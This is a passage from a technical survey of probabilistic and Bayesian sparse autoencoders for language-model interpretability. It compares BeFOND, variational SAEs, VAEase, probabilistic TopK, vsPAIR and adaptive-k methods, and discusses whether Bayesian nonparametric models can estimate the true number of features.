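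The mean-field baseline is probably the most informative comparison because, like BeFOND, it infers on/off probabilities iteratively, and it uses more inference steps. It did worse than BatchTopK at every width on both tests, and its probing accuracy fell as the dictionary grew. So replacing the encoder with approximate Bayesian inference was not enough to improve on an SAE. BeFOND's advantage must come largely from the natural-gradient learning rule, the rolling prior or other details of training, but the Gemma experiments do not separate their effects.

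They also provide little evidence about the probabilities themselves. Before scoring BeFOND, Vafaii and colleagues set every probability of 0.5 or below to zero, so a feature with a probability of 0.4 counted as off. One reported measure, the AUC, does depend on graded outputs, because it measures how well a score ranks positive examples above negative ones. With a single feature and 16,384 atoms, BeFOND had higher accuracy than BatchTopK but a lower AUC (0.781 versus 0.798). At the largest width, their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.805 and 0.803. The mean-field baseline's AUC and accuracy were the same to three decimal places at every width, as would be expected if its outputs were almost always near 0 or 1 and the tasks had equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

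Probing accuracy peaked within the first few inference steps, whereas RAVEL scores generally improved with more steps. The rolling prior makes the probabilities more extreme at each step, so the number of steps that scores best on either test may not give the most accurate probabilities.

### Computing cost

Vafaii and colleagues timed the first million training tokens on eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors. With 16,384 atoms, BeFOND took 33 seconds and BatchTopK took 2.7. With 524,288 atoms, BeFOND took 989 seconds, BatchTopK took 70, and the mean-field baseline took 78. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK because it repeats its inference steps for each input and has to solve large systems of equations to update its dictionary.

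If these rates held throughout training, 50 million tokens would take BeFOND about 14 hours at the largest width and BatchTopK about an hour. A billion tokens would take BeFOND 11.5 days and BatchTopK 19.5 hours. BeFOND's running time is long but feasible, so it alone no longer rules out a probabilistic feature model for language-model activations.

With 524,288 atoms, BeFOND matched the probing score of the corresponding Gemma Scope SAE after about 6 million tokens, compared with the 8 billion used to train that SAE. BeFOND therefore needed over 1,000 times less data, but the saving in computing time would be closer to 90 times if a JumpReLU SAE takes about as much computing time per token as BatchTopK. The baselines in the table had the same amount of data as BeFOND but much less computing time. In the 14 hours that BeFOND needs for 50 million tokens, BatchTopK could process about 700 million.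 More data would probably improve BatchTopK somewhat, but the Gemma Scope results suggest that this would not close the gap on RAVEL.

### What BeFOND leaves out

BeFOND is Bayesian only about which features are active. The user fixes the number of atoms before training, as with an SAE, and the atoms and prior probabilities $\pi_i$ are point estimates. BeFOND has no feature strengths, so an active feature always contributes its whole atom. If the network represents a concept at varying strengths, BeFOND can only approximate this with several atoms in similar directions, which would spread the concept's probability over them.

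A beta distribution for each feature's frequency, as in beta process factor analysis, would be easy to add because it needs only two numbers per feature, and the update from Shah and colleagues provides both. Feature strengths would need a mean and a variance for each feature at each token, along with new inference and learning rules.

Letting the data determine the number of features would take much more computation, because a truncated beta process could need many millions of atoms. BeFOND's training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. Training a dictionary of 4.2 million atoms, eight times its largest so far, on a billion tokens would take about three months on the same eight processors.

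## Adding random sampling to an existing sparse autoencoder

A way to add uncertainty to an SAE with less compute is to keep its one-step encoder but have it output a distribution of strengths for each feature. The decoder then receives a random draw from each distribution. Inference still takes a single pass, so this needs little more compute than an ordinary SAE. Whether it works depends on where the randomness enters. In the simplest design, the noise is so disruptive that two passes over the same token activate mostly different features.

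### The sampling step and the KL penalty

The idea comes from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. Its encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each feature, and the decoder receives

$$z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim N(0,1)$$

All the randomness is in $\epsilon_i$, so training can still work out how a small change in $\mu_i$ or $\sigma_i$ would affect the reconstruction. The loss adds a KL penalty, which measures how far each feature's distribution is from a standard normal prior:

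$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i \tfrac12\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2\right)$$

The penalty is zero when $\mu_i = 0$ and $\sigma_i = 1$, in which case the feature's value is noise that carries no information about the input. Without the penalty, the encoder could reduce the error by shrinking every $\sigma_i$ to zero, which would turn the VAE into an ordinary autoencoder.

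Noise limits the information a feature can carry to at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + \mathrm{Var}(\mu_i)/\sigma_i^2)$ bits. If the variance of the mean across tokens and the variance of the noise are both 1, the limit is half a bit. That is less than the one bit needed to convey reliably whether a feature is on when it is on half the time. Researchers hoped that this limit would improve the dictionary, because noise would blur the difference between two nearly identical features and training might then merge them into one more general feature.

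A normal distribution gives no probability to exactly zero, so the features in a VAE have no "off" state. In an early attempt, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the KL penalty alone did not make the features sparse, so they added the TopK rule. The resulting variational SAE reconstructed activations less accurately than an ordinary TopK SAE and had many more dead features.

### Fixing the variance removes the sampling

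Two members of that team then ran a controlled study to find out why. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) used GELU-1L, a one-layer language model with 512-dimensional activation vectors. Their SAEs had 2,048 features, with 256 active per token. They trained each main configuration with 13 random seeds to separate real differences from chance.

By default, public implementations fix every $\sigma_i$ at 1, and the code then skips sampling and uses $z = \mu$. The KL penalty reduces to $\tfrac12\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, so the supposedly variational SAE is a TopK SAE with a squared L2 penalty on its activations. When Baker and Li gave both versions the same weights and data, the losses agreed to within three parts in ten million.

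The two versions still scored differently after training, and Baker and Li traced the difference to five implementation details, such as the initial size of the decoder's weights. They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the mean. The variational version scored 0.828 and the L2 version 0.846 when two of the five details were unmatched, but the difference was only 0.0003 when all five matched. A researcher who ignored these details could easily have blamed the variational method for the gap.

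The L2 penalty does not favour general features either. If one feature supplies a component of size $c$, the penalty is $c^2$. If two features with the same direction each supply half, the total penalty is $2(c/2)^2 = c^2/2$. The penalty therefore favours duplicate atoms, the opposite of what the researchers hoped for.

Baker and colleagues had also reported slightly more robust features on some benchmarks. Baker and Li checked this on one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, after trimming the ordinary SAE to 1,474 live features, the same number as the variational one. The variational SAE scored 0.102 against the ordinary SAE's 0.020 on a benchmark that deletes features to stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute. It scored 0.106 against 0.191 on a benchmark that tests whether deleting the features for one class leaves the other classes intact. These results conflict and come from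 only one pair of SAEs, so there is no good evidence of a benefit.

### Noise before the selection

When Baker and Li let the encoder learn $\sigma$ and turned sampling on, the variance explained by the reconstruction fell from 0.900 for the ordinary TopK SAE to 0.329 with the smallest positive KL weight. Larger weights lowered it further. Removing the KL penalty raised it only to 0.351, which recovers about 4% of the drop, so the other 96% comes from sampling itself.

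The encoder causes a problem by adding noise to all 2,048 features before it picks the 256 largest in magnitude. In a trained SAE without noise, the median gap between the 256th and 257th scores was 0.0001, and 99% of gaps were below about 0.0006. The smallest noise the code allowed had a standard deviation of 0.05. Even with a gap of 0.0006, noise of that size puts the two features in the wrong order 49.7% of the time.

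Swapping two nearly tied features would do little harm, but the noise also swapped features whose means were much further apart. At a noise level of 0.223, only 29% of the selected features were among the 256 with the largest means. Another 24% had a mean of exactly zero, so the encoder had switched them off and they were selected only because of the noise.

Baker and Li measured this churn by encoding each token twice with independent noise and computing the Jaccard index, which is the number of features selected both times divided by the number selected at least once. The index averaged 0.109, compared with 0.067 for two random selections. This means the two passes shared about 50 of the 256 features each selected, compared with 32 by chance.

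The next table shows how the results changed with the initial noise level for three selection rules. "VE" is variance explained.

| Initial noise | TopK VE | TopK Jaccard | BatchTopK VE | BatchTopK Jaccard | JumpReLU VE | JumpReLU Jaccard | JumpReLU active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 1 | 0.951 | 1 | 0.921 | 1 | 270 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.769 | 0.210 | 0.785 | 0.709 | 270 |
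| 0.082 | 0.720 | 0.262 | 0.737 | 0.188 | 0.771 | 0.722 | 269 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 0.483 | 0.097 | 0.635 | 0.553 | 331 |
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 0.246 | 0.076 | 0.340 | 0.263 | 122 |

The encoder could have learned to reduce its noise, but the results depended heavily on the starting noise level, so training evidently did not do this well. Even at the lowest noise level, TopK's variance explained fell by 0.15.

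BatchTopK was no more stable than TopK, although it lets one token gain a feature while another loses one. JumpReLU was much more stable. It compares each feature with its own threshold. TopK couples the features, as *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) points out, so noise that promotes one feature must push another out. But JumpReLU's number of active features drifted from the target of 256, to 122 at the highest noise level and 331 at a lower one.

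Churn also does not explain all of JumpReLU's loss. Among the runs with 240 to 320 active features, the Jaccard index stayed between 0.71 and 0.72, while variance explained rose from 0.68 to 0.785 as the noise fell. The remaining loss probably comes from noise in the strengths of features that stay on.

One could run such an encoder many times and treat the fraction of passes in which a feature is selected as its inclusion probability. But that fraction changes with the noise level even when the evidence for the feature stays the same. For example, a feature whose mean is 0.1 below a fixed cutoff would be selected in about 2% of passes at a noise level of 0.05 and in 33% at 0.223.

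The study covers only one small model, one layer and one dictionary size. Its SAEs had an unusually large number of active features, equal to half the number of dimensions in the space. The gaps at the cutoff might be wider with fewer active features, so the numbers may not carry over to other SAEs. But the mechanism applies whenever the noise is large compared with the differences between scores.

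### VAEase

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, identify a different problem, which affects VAEs even without TopK. Suppose the decoder is linear, with atoms $w_i$, and the reconstruction noise has variance $\gamma$. The terms of the loss that involve $\sigma_i$ are then

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 \lVert w_i\rVert^2}{2\gamma} + \tfrac12\left(\sigma_i^2 - \log\sigma_i^2\right), \qquad \text{with a minimum at} \quad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + \lVert w_i\rVert^2}$$

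The input $x$ does not appear in this formula, so the best noise level for a feature is the same on every token, whether or not the feature is present. A feature's value can become pure noise ($\sigma_i = 1$) only if its atom shrinks to zero, which removes the feature from every token. A plain VAE therefore tends to use one fixed set of features for all inputs, whereas an SAE can use different features for different inputs.

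Their remedy, VAEase, multiplies each draw by a gate that depends on its noise level:

$$\tilde{z}_i = (1-\sigma_i)\,z_i$$

The decoder receives zero if $\sigma_i = 1$ and almost the full value if $\sigma_i$ is close to 0. The noise that reaches it has standard deviation $\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)$, which vanishes in both cases. A feature can therefore be off for one token without losing its atom, and VAEase doesn't need a hand-tuned $k$ or sparsity penalty.

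Lu and colleagues prove that this works under idealised conditions. In Theorem 4.5, they assume that the data lie on several smooth, low-dimensional surfaces and that there are at least as many features as the sum of the surfaces' dimensions. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the best VAEase solutions reconstruct the data perfectly, and the number of active features at almost every point equals the dimension of the surface it lies on. They also show that an ordinary VAE cannot do this on some datasets.

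By Theorem 4.7, the VAEase loss for a single input has a unique minimum, apart from equivalent solutions with flipped signs, when the decoder's directions are known and mutually perpendicular. An SAE's loss with common sparsity penalties can have $2^d$ local minima in $d$ dimensions, which can make the best solution harder to find.

Neither theorem shows that VAEase would find the right features in a language model. Theorem 4.5 gives the number of active features but not their directions, and its proof allows a nonlinear decoder, which SAEs lack. Theorem 4.7 applies only when atoms do not overlap, which excludes superposition.

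On synthetic data from three four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 features, close to the true dimension of each subspace. A TopK SAE used 10, 10 and 7, even though $k$ was 4, because it activated different features for different points in the same subspace. The VAE used 13 for each subspace, as expected from the fixed-set argument.

Lu and colleagues also tested it on about 2.1 million activation vectors from a Pythia language model, with 512 dimensions:

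| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active features |
|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |
| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| SAE with a logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| SAE with an L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |

VAEase's error was 12% lower than the TopK SAE's, and it used a quarter fewer features. However, every method had only 300 features for 512 dimensions, whereas SAEs normally have many times more features than dimensions. The experiment shows that VAEase can compress activations efficiently, but not that it can separate features in superposition. Lu and colleagues did not examine whether people could interpret the features.

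VAEase uses randomness to train a better sparse autoencoder, but it does not provide inclusion probabilities. Although $1-\sigma_i$ is near 1 for active features and near 0 for inactive ones, $\sigma_i$ is the noise in the feature's value, and the loss does not train $1-\sigma_i$ to match how often the feature is present. In the theoretical limit, $\sigma_i$ is almost always near 0 or 1, which leaves no room for degrees of confidence. The decoder also uses $\sigma_i$, which the encoder computes from the input being reconstructed, so the loss no longer corresponds to a proper generative model with a posterior to approximate.

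### Random gates

Baker and Li suggest moving the noise into the decision about whether a feature is on. This requires separating that decision from the feature's strength. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, had already separated the two, but without randomness.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models*, add random gates to TopK. They use the Binary Concrete distribution, a smooth version of a coin flip. If $a$ is the log-odds that a gate is open and $S$ is the logistic function, the gate's value is

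$$g = S\!\left(\frac{a + \log u - \log(1-u)}{T}\right), \qquad u \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

The value exceeds one half with probability $S(a)$. At a low temperature $T$, it is nearly always close to 0 or 1, but it still changes smoothly with $a$, so gradient descent still works. The randomness also fades when $a$ is far from zero, whereas the Gaussian noise in Baker and Li's encoder had a fixed minimum even for a feature that was clearly present.

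The random gates help with training because ordinary TopK passes no reconstruction gradient to features it does not select. A feature that always ranks too low can stay dead, but random gates occasionally give it a chance to contribute and improve. On GPT-2 and Qwen3, Li and colleagues found that their method had better trade-offs than the baselines when few features were active, and more live features.

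They also found that activation strengths were more strongly correlated with confidence that the feature was present. This is a useful improvement over ordinary SAE magnitudes, but a score can correlate perfectly with the probability that a feature is present and still be a poor estimate of it. For example, if features with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are present 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, the correlation is perfect but every score is far too low. Probabilistic TopK has therefore been shown to help with training on language models, but it remains unproven as a way to estimate inclusion probabilities.

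### Encoders with a separate on/off probability

A spike-and-slab encoder gives the on/off choice a probability of its own. For each feature it outputs the probability $\omega_i$ that the feature is on, and the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its strength if it is. If the prior probability of being on is $\rho$, the KL penalty for one feature is

$$\frac{\omega_i}{2}\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_i^2\right) + \omega_i\log\frac{\omega_i}{\rho} + (1-\omega_i)\log\frac{1-\omega_i}{1-\rho}$$

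The first part is the ordinary VAE penalty, weighted by the probability that the feature is on. The rest penalises changes to that probability, as in BeFOND's free energy. This separates uncertainty about whether a feature is present from uncertainty about how strong it is.

*Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (Solomon, Leburu and Chung, 2026) describes a recent version for reconstructing images from incomplete or noisy measurements. One autoencoder, with a spike-and-slab encoder, represents the clean images. A second represents the measurements, and a learned function converts its output into $\omega$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the clean image. To train the on/off choice, the method draws a uniform random number $u$ and switches feature $i$ on if $u > 1-\omega_i$; otherwise the feature is exactly zero. This step has no useful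 gradient, so training uses the gradient of a steep logistic curve instead.

This design comes closest of those in this section to giving a true inclusion probability, because its prior gives positive probability to exactly zero. But the experiments, none of which used a language model, show that $\omega_i$ may not work as one in practice. On medical scans, the predicted $\omega_i$ varied across inputs with a standard deviation of only 0.008 on average, compared with 0.178 for $\mu_i$. Most values were near 0.3 or near 1. If $\omega_i$ is about 0.3 on every scan, it is something like the feature's overall frequency, $\pi_k$ in the earlier models, and doesn't indicate whether the feature is present in a particular scan. Solomon and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used the same prior $\rho$ for every input, whereas the method they simplified used a prior that depended on the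 data.

According to its paper, vsPAIR is not designed to produce calibrated uncertainty, and it was overconfident overall in tests on damaged images of handwritten digits. Its predicted variance ranged from about 0.005 to 0.03, while its squared errors reached 0.16. The two were correlated, so the model was less certain about harder images. An optional penalty of $\omega_i(1-\omega_i)$ also pushes the predicted probabilities away from 0.5, which would hide real doubt about whether a feature is on.

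The digit experiments also measured how consistently features were active across 30 samples for the same image. On average, about 39 of the 784 features were active, but only 11.5 were active in all 30 samples. A simpler version without the paired autoencoders had 24 active features, of which 2.6 were active in every sample. Even a feature that should be active with 90% probability would be active in all 30 samples only 4% of the time. The instability could therefore come from a faulty encoder or from real uncertainty about which features are present, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

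On language models, this encoder would also have the limits of mean-field inference, because it draws each feature's on/off choice independently. If it uses one projection per feature, it would have the limits of single-projection encoders as well.

### Signs of failure

Anyone adding randomness to an SAE can check for four problems, three of which appeared in Baker and Li's experiments and one in those of Solomon and colleagues:

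- **Selection churn.** Encode each token twice with different random draws and calculate the Jaccard index. Beating chance is too low a bar in a wide dictionary. With 16,384 features and 80 active, an index of 0.05 is 20 times the chance level, yet the two passes share only about 8 of their 80 features. Some churn is appropriate if the model is uncertain, but features with probabilities near 1 should almost always stay on.
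- **Drifting sparsity.** Compare the number of active features with the target before comparing anything else. Across all ten of Baker and Li's JumpReLU settings, stability and reconstruction had a correlation of 0.96. Among the seven with similar sparsity, it was −0.55.
- **Unused features.** Measure how often each feature is active, since counting those that are ever active can hide the problem. In the ordinary TopK SAE, 99.3% of features were active at least once in a million tokens, but 75.4% were active at less than a tenth of the average rate. Some features may be rare because the concepts they track are rare, so the best comparison is an ordinary SAE with the same width and sparsity.
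- **Probabilities that ignore the input.** Calculate how much each feature's probability varies across tokens. If it barely changes, as in vsPAIR, it is closer to a frequency than to an inclusion probability.

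## Judging whether the inferred number of features means anything

A Bayesian nonparametric model infers how many features are active in each input and how many exist in total. The number per input is easier to interpret, and several recent SAEs already let it vary without Bayesian inference. The total can depend heavily on the prior and the noise model, even when the model fits the data well.

### Rules that vary the number per input

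A TopK SAE with $k = 80$ activates 80 features whether the input is a blank line or a dense legal sentence. BatchTopK lets the number vary between inputs by fixing only the total across a batch. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK across a range of $k$.

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, independently proposed nearly the same rule under the name Mutual Choice. His second rule, Feature Choice, reverses TopK by assigning each feature the tokens on which it scores highest. The feature of rank $i$ gets a number of tokens proportional to $1/(i+b)^a$, a Zipf curve like the one for word frequencies. On GPT-2, both rules preserved more of the language model's performance than TopK at the same sparsity. Feature Choice also left no dead features, whereas 7% were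 dead in Gao and colleagues' TopK SAE with 16 million atoms. But the rule forces every feature to be active somewhere in each batch, so the lack of dead features is not evidence that all those features exist in the network.

Yao, Zhang and Du (2026), in *AdaptiveK*, set $k$ from the complexity of the text. GPT-4.1-mini rated texts from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary and syntax, and a linear probe learned to predict the overall score $c$ from the activation vector of the last token. The SAE then uses

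$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max}-k_{\min}}{1+\exp\left[-s\left(\frac{c-c_{\min}}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}-\frac12\right)\right]}$$

where $s$ sets how steeply $k$ rises with complexity. On eight language models, this gave lower reconstruction error than fixed $k$ at the same average sparsity. For Gemma-2-2B, the average $k$ rose from 112 for the simplest texts to 275 for the most complex. The formula guarantees such a rise, so the rise can't confirm that complex texts contain more features.

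*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) learns the number of active features, $k$, without complexity labels. A small network predicts $k$ for each input, and a smooth version of TopK makes it possible to train that network on the reconstruction error. A penalty discourages the average $k$ from exceeding a budget. The final phase of training switches to ordinary TopK because the smooth version allows information to be hidden in features with tiny weights.

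Stępień and colleagues compared three of these methods on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 atoms. Absorption, described earlier, occurs when a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. Splitting is the average number of features that share one concept. Lower scores are better for both.

| Target $k$ | Method | Average active features | Variance explained | Absorption | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
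| 20 | TopK | 20.0 | 0.828 | 0.255 | 3.04 |
| 20 | BatchTopK | 19.5 | 0.831 | 0.317 | 2.89 |
| 20 | SoftSAE | 18.0 | 0.821 | 0.299 | 2.39 |
| 40 | TopK | 40.0 | 0.857 | 0.275 | 2.15 |
| 40 | BatchTopK | 38.3 | 0.857 | 0.267 | 1.81 |
| 40 | SoftSAE | 36.7 | 0.846 | 0.226 | 1.35 |
| 80 | TopK | 80.0 | 0.882 | 0.159 | 1.23 |
| 80 | BatchTopK | 75.6 | 0.882 | 0.116 | 1.04 |
| 80 | SoftSAE | 74.4 | 0.874 | 0.093 | 1.00 |

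SoftSAE reconstructs slightly worse than TopK, partly because it uses fewer features, but it splits concepts less. It took about six hours to train, compared with two and a half for the others. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries, had absorption scores of 0.105, 0.056 and 0.015, much lower than all three methods. Varying $k$ therefore helps, but how an SAE organises its dictionary seems to matter more for absorption.

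None of these experiments compares the chosen number with a known true one, and a test on images gives some reason to doubt the chosen number. SoftSAE's predicted $k$ fell less when Stępień and colleagues covered parts of complex images with black rectangles than when they blurred or filled in the same parts. They suggest that the network treats the rectangles' sharp edges as information.

### What a posterior over the number would add

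All of these rules output a single number, whereas a posterior gives a probability for each possible number. In the earlier example with two overlapping atoms, the posterior gave a 92.3% probability to exactly one active feature, whereas an SAE with a shared threshold would report none or two. In a related criticism of BatchTopK, Stępień and colleagues argue that several high scores may reflect redundancy instead of several distinct concepts.

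The separate inclusion probabilities are enough to calculate the expected number, because it is simply their sum. They are not enough to calculate the uncertainty. If $J$ is the number of active features and $r_i$ is the inclusion probability of feature $i$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(J) = \sum_i r_i(1-r_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j)$$

Explaining away makes the covariances negative. In the two-atom example, the standard deviation of $J$ is 0.27, but it would be 0.71 if the features were independent. A mean-field method drops the covariances, so its uncertainty about $J$ can be wrong even if every inclusion probability is right.

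A posterior also accounts for features that are individually unlikely. Suppose 40 features are almost certainly active at a token and another 200 each have a 5% chance of being active. The expected number of active features is about 50, but counting only those with a probability above 50% would give 40. The ten missing features might matter for a safety monitor.

### Why the total may never settle

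A Dirichlet process mixture is the clustering counterpart of the IBP. Each input belongs to one cluster, and the number of clusters can grow with the data. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that its posterior does not converge on the true number of clusters. Let $G$ be the true number of clusters and $G_N$ the number among the first $N$ inputs. Under fairly general conditions, it holds with probability 1 that

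$$\limsup_{N\to\infty} P(G_N = G \mid \text{first } N \text{ inputs}) < 1$$

The model never becomes and stays certain of the right answer, however much data it sees.

This happens because the prior puts little or no penalty on tiny extra clusters. With 1,000 inputs and a concentration parameter of 1, a standard setting, the prior probability that all the inputs form one cluster is 1/1,000. The probability that 999 of them form a cluster and one stands alone is 1/999, because any of the 1,000 inputs could be the one left out. Splitting off an input typically changes the likelihood by only a constant factor, so the data aren't enough to rule out the extra cluster. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises the theorem, with one condition on the prior over groupings and a separate one on the likelihood.

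In simulations with four true clusters, Miller and Harrison often found four large clusters and a few tiny ones. The estimated distribution of the data can still be accurate, because tiny clusters barely affect it. They therefore describe the problem as a misuse of the model, which works well for estimating densities. A prior on a finite number of components gives consistent estimates of that number if the rest of the model is correct. It was an open question whether discarding tiny clusters would also give consistent estimates.

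The theorem does not cover feature models, but a similar calculation suggests that they have the same problem. Suppose an IBP model has found all the true features, and consider adding a false one that is active at a single token. By the formula for $P([Z])$, this multiplies the prior probability by $\alpha/N$, and there are $N$ tokens to choose from. Let $B_n$ be the factor by which the new feature changes the likelihood at token $n$, averaged over all possible atoms. The posterior odds of one extra feature against none are then

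$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} B_n \;\to\; \alpha$$

because $B_n$ averages 1 when the model is correct. With $\alpha = 50$, the true total would get a posterior probability below 2%, even with unlimited data.

This limit may be too far away to matter for language models. In high dimensions, the average of 1 comes almost entirely from extremely rare tokens. Suppose there are 2,304 dimensions, and the new atom and the noise at each token both have a typical length of 1. For ordinary noise, $B_n$ is then about $10^{-97}$, so a billion tokens would almost certainly produce no false features of this kind. This conclusion depends on the noise being Gaussian.

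### What theory guarantees for feature models

Chen, Gao and Zhao (2013), in *Posterior Contraction Rates of the Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Processes*, proved the first convergence results for the IBP posterior. They studied the feature-similarity matrix $ZZ^\top$, whose entries are the numbers of features that pairs of inputs share. With $N$ inputs, $D$ dimensions and $K_0$ true features, the posterior concentrates on matrices that satisfy

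$$\lVert ZZ^\top - Z_0Z_0^\top\rVert_F^2 \;\le\; M\,\frac{K_0^4 N^3}{D}$$

where $Z_0$ is the true on/off table and $M$ is a constant. The result requires $NK_0^2/D$ to approach zero, so there must be far more dimensions than inputs. This can hold in genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. For a billion tokens, 16,384 features and 2,304 dimensions, the ratio is about $10^{14}$.

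*Posterior Contraction Rate of Sparse Latent Feature Models with Application to Proteomics* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) relaxed the requirement when features are active in only a small share of inputs. The number of dimensions then has to grow faster than $N(\log N)^2$, rather than $N^3$ as in the earlier result. For a billion tokens, $N(\log N)^2$ is still about 430 billion.

Even where these theorems apply, they do not determine the total number of features. Suppose there are three tokens and three features, and each pair of tokens shares one feature that the third token lacks. Now suppose there are four features, one shared by all three tokens and one unique to each. In both cases every token has two features and every pair shares one, so $ZZ^\top$ is identical. In the model that both papers use, with on/off features and Gaussian atoms, the distribution of the data depends on the features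 only through this matrix. Extra data dimensions therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and the choice between them depends on the prior. Under the one-parameter IBP, the four-feature case is 8/3 times as probable as the three-feature case if $\alpha = 1$, but the three-feature case is nearly 4 times as probable if $\alpha = 0.1$.

### False features from wrong assumptions

Miller and Harrison expected misspecification (a mismatch between a model's assumptions and the data) to severely distort such estimates in most applications. Two mismatches are especially likely for activation vectors.

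When a network represents a single continuous quantity along a curve, the inferred number of features depends on the noise level, sparsity and sign of feature strengths that the model assumes. Suppose the time of day traces a circle of radius 1 in the activation space. If each input activates one feature of adjustable strength, keeping the error below 0.1 everywhere takes 32 features, each covering a short arc, and keeping it below 0.05 takes 63. If two features can be active together, four are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly, or two if strengths can be negative.

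Lubana and colleagues prove a general version of this for SAEs. If the data vary locally in at least as many directions as the SAE has active features, an accurate SAE must use different sets of features for some neighbouring points. Someone inspecting the 32 atoms might well find a clear meaning for each, such as "around 3 p.m.", so checking interpretability alone would not reveal the problem.

The second mismatch is noise of the wrong shape. In the calculation with 2,304 dimensions, suppose the squared length of the noise at one token is $c$ times its expected value. Then

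$$B_n = \exp\left[D\left(\frac{c}{4} - \frac{\ln 2}{2}\right)\right]$$

At $c = 1$ this is the earlier $10^{-97}$, but at $c = 1.5$ it is about $10^{28}$. A false feature becomes more likely than not once $c$ exceeds about 1.42, even though its prior odds at that token are only 50 in a billion. Gaussian noise would almost never reach this threshold, 14 standard deviations above the mean. But the "noise" in a feature model is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and adaptive SAEs exist because some tokens are harder to reconstruct than others. If one token in a thousand exceeded this threshold, each in a different direction, a billion tokens would produce about a million false features.

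Letting the noise level vary between tokens would remove most of these false features. Ignoring features that are active on only one token would too, but it would not help with the circle, where every false feature is active on many tokens.

### Tokens that depend on their neighbours

The IBP also treats tokens as exchangeable, an assumption that Lubana and colleagues show suits text poorly. They measured the intrinsic dimension of activation vectors, roughly the number of independent ways in which the vectors vary, at each position in a text. It rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant for an artificial signal whose statistics did not change over time. If intrinsic dimension tracks the number of concepts, as they assume, later tokens need more features than earlier ones. In the IBP, as in a standard SAE, the expected number of features is the same at every position.

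Exchangeability also distorts the evidence for each feature. Suppose a feature is active on all 500 tokens of one document and nowhere else in a billion tokens. The IBP counts 500 appearances, although they may all reflect a single event, such as the introduction of a character. It also sets the prior probability that the next token has the feature at 1 in 2 million, whether or not the previous token had it.

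Samuel Gershman, Peter Frazier and David Blei proposed a distance-dependent IBP that drops the exchangeability assumption. Each token can introduce new features and inherit others through links to other tokens. Links are less likely between distant tokens, so nearby tokens tend to share features. However, inference is harder without exchangeability.

The phylogenetic IBP arranges the inputs on a tree, so one could place tokens from the same document on the same branch. Chen and colleagues studied a version with two groups. A correct grouping improved the guaranteed rate of convergence, and an incorrect one gave a rate no worse than the ordinary IBP's. This suggests that adding such structure carries little risk, though the result again requires far more dimensions than inputs.

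Lubana and colleagues' solution, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part. Only the new part has to be sparse and independent over time. On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as BatchTopK, and the predictable part made up roughly 75% to 80% of the reconstruction's length. A Bayesian model could also apply an IBP to the new part alone. That would make exchangeability more plausible, although Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the new parts may still depend on one another. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead learns a separate timescale for each feature.

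### Do larger dictionaries find the same features?

If a network has a definite set of features, a larger dictionary should contain the same features as a smaller one, plus rarer ones. Feature splitting seems to contradict this, because a broad feature in a small SAE often breaks into narrower ones in a larger SAE. The number of features would then depend on dictionary width.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that splitting is often temporary. They assume that each vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed set, and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that the set is then unique in the sense that any smaller dictionary that fits equally well must sometimes use at least $2K$ features for one input. Under these assumptions, the total number of features is a real property of the network.

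Their "recovery principle" covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. If $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$, a well-trained dictionary of width $m$ recovers the feature whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the features are ordered from most to least common and $C$ is a constant. A small dictionary should therefore contain the most common features, and a larger one should keep them.

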